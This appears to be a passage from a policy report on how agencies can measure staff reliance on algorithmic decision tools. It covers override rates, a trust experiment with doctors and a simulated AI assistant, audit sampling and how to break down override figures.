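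A target for agreement with the tool could have pushed the teams in these trials towards worse decisions. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the Colorado agency had based its decisions on the score alone, or had required an investigation above a certain score. They concluded that staff with the tool probably did better than either policy would have. This was a simulation, and staff in the trial could choose not to consult the tool, so it doesn't show how well people would use a score they had to open every time.

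### Stated trust and the next decision

Asking staff how much they trust a tool can help predict how critically they will treat its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with doctors who diagnosed a series of 30 invented patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI assistant's advice, and made a final choice. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

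When a caseworker and a tool agree, the tool may not have influenced her at all. Most office records can't be used to tell whether it did, but recording her first choice solves this problem. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore measured reliance only in cases where a person's first answer differed from the assistant's, and counted how often the person switched.

In this experiment, doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher. Because more trust came with less under-reliance but more over-reliance, an employer should not treat a rising trust score as good news in itself.

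Srinivasan and Thomason tried several methods, including machine learning, but none could accurately identify moments of high or low trust from people's interactions with the assistant alone. Their tasks were simple and fully recorded. An employer is unlikely to succeed with ordinary office logs, since a caseworker may accept advice she doesn't trust because her manager is watching. The employer would do better to ask her, with protections that let her answer honestly.

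The link between trust and reliance may be weaker at work than it was in the experiment. Nobody penalised the doctors for disagreeing with the assistant, and they learned at once whether it had been right. A hotline screener may never learn what happened to a child whose case she closed. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies of human-AI decisions that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. Seven used simulated AI, and researchers have not agreed on standard measures. The results are more useful for deciding what an agency should measure than for predicting the figures it will find.

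### When an override rate is worth reporting

An override rate is informative only if staff can override the tool freely. That means they have no target for overrides, face no penalty for a high rate, and do about as much paperwork when they agree as when they disagree. Allegheny asked for written reasons only when supervisors rejected a mandatory label. An agency could instead ask for a short reason in a random tenth of all cases, including those where staff agreed with the tool. Managers could still look for prejudice, and they would also find staff who accept everything without reading it.

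Staff must also have seen the advice and had some means of judging it. The Pennsylvania judges often had not seen it. A caseworker who sees only a score, without the claimant's documents or any experience of working without the tool, has no means of judging it, so her agreement is weak evidence of anything. In a small random sample of cases, the agency could hide the advice until she has recorded her own decision. This would show how often the tool changes her mind and keep her in practice.

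Someone independent then has to check a sample of both accepted and rejected advice against the correct decision. Auditors can do this alongside an outcome audit, but they may find too little wrong advice to measure how often staff reject it. If the tool is wrong in 3 percent of cases, a random sample of 600 will contain only about 18 pieces of wrong advice. If staff rejected half of those, the margin of error on that rejection rate would be about 23 percentage points. To get more cases, the agency could look back at known faults, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, or give staff practice cases with planted errors. Practice cases are easier to arrange, but staff may be more or less careful when no real family is involved.

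The agency should also report how it counted. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff declined to investigate 34 percent of the reports labelled mandatory. Cheng and colleagues, working from the data before the correction, found that supervisors overrode the mandatory label for 21.0 percent of the children who had one. The studies covered overlapping periods in the same office but excluded different cases, and Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores where the fault had distorted the originals.

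Finally, the agency should break down the override rate as it would appeal figures, and by the direction of the override and the experience of the staff. The overall rate could stay at 15 percent while staff began overriding the tool twice as often for claimants with irregular wages and half as often for an equally large group. If this began the week after an update, and the written reasons mentioned miscounted payslips, the agency would know which calculation to check before any claimant had appealed.
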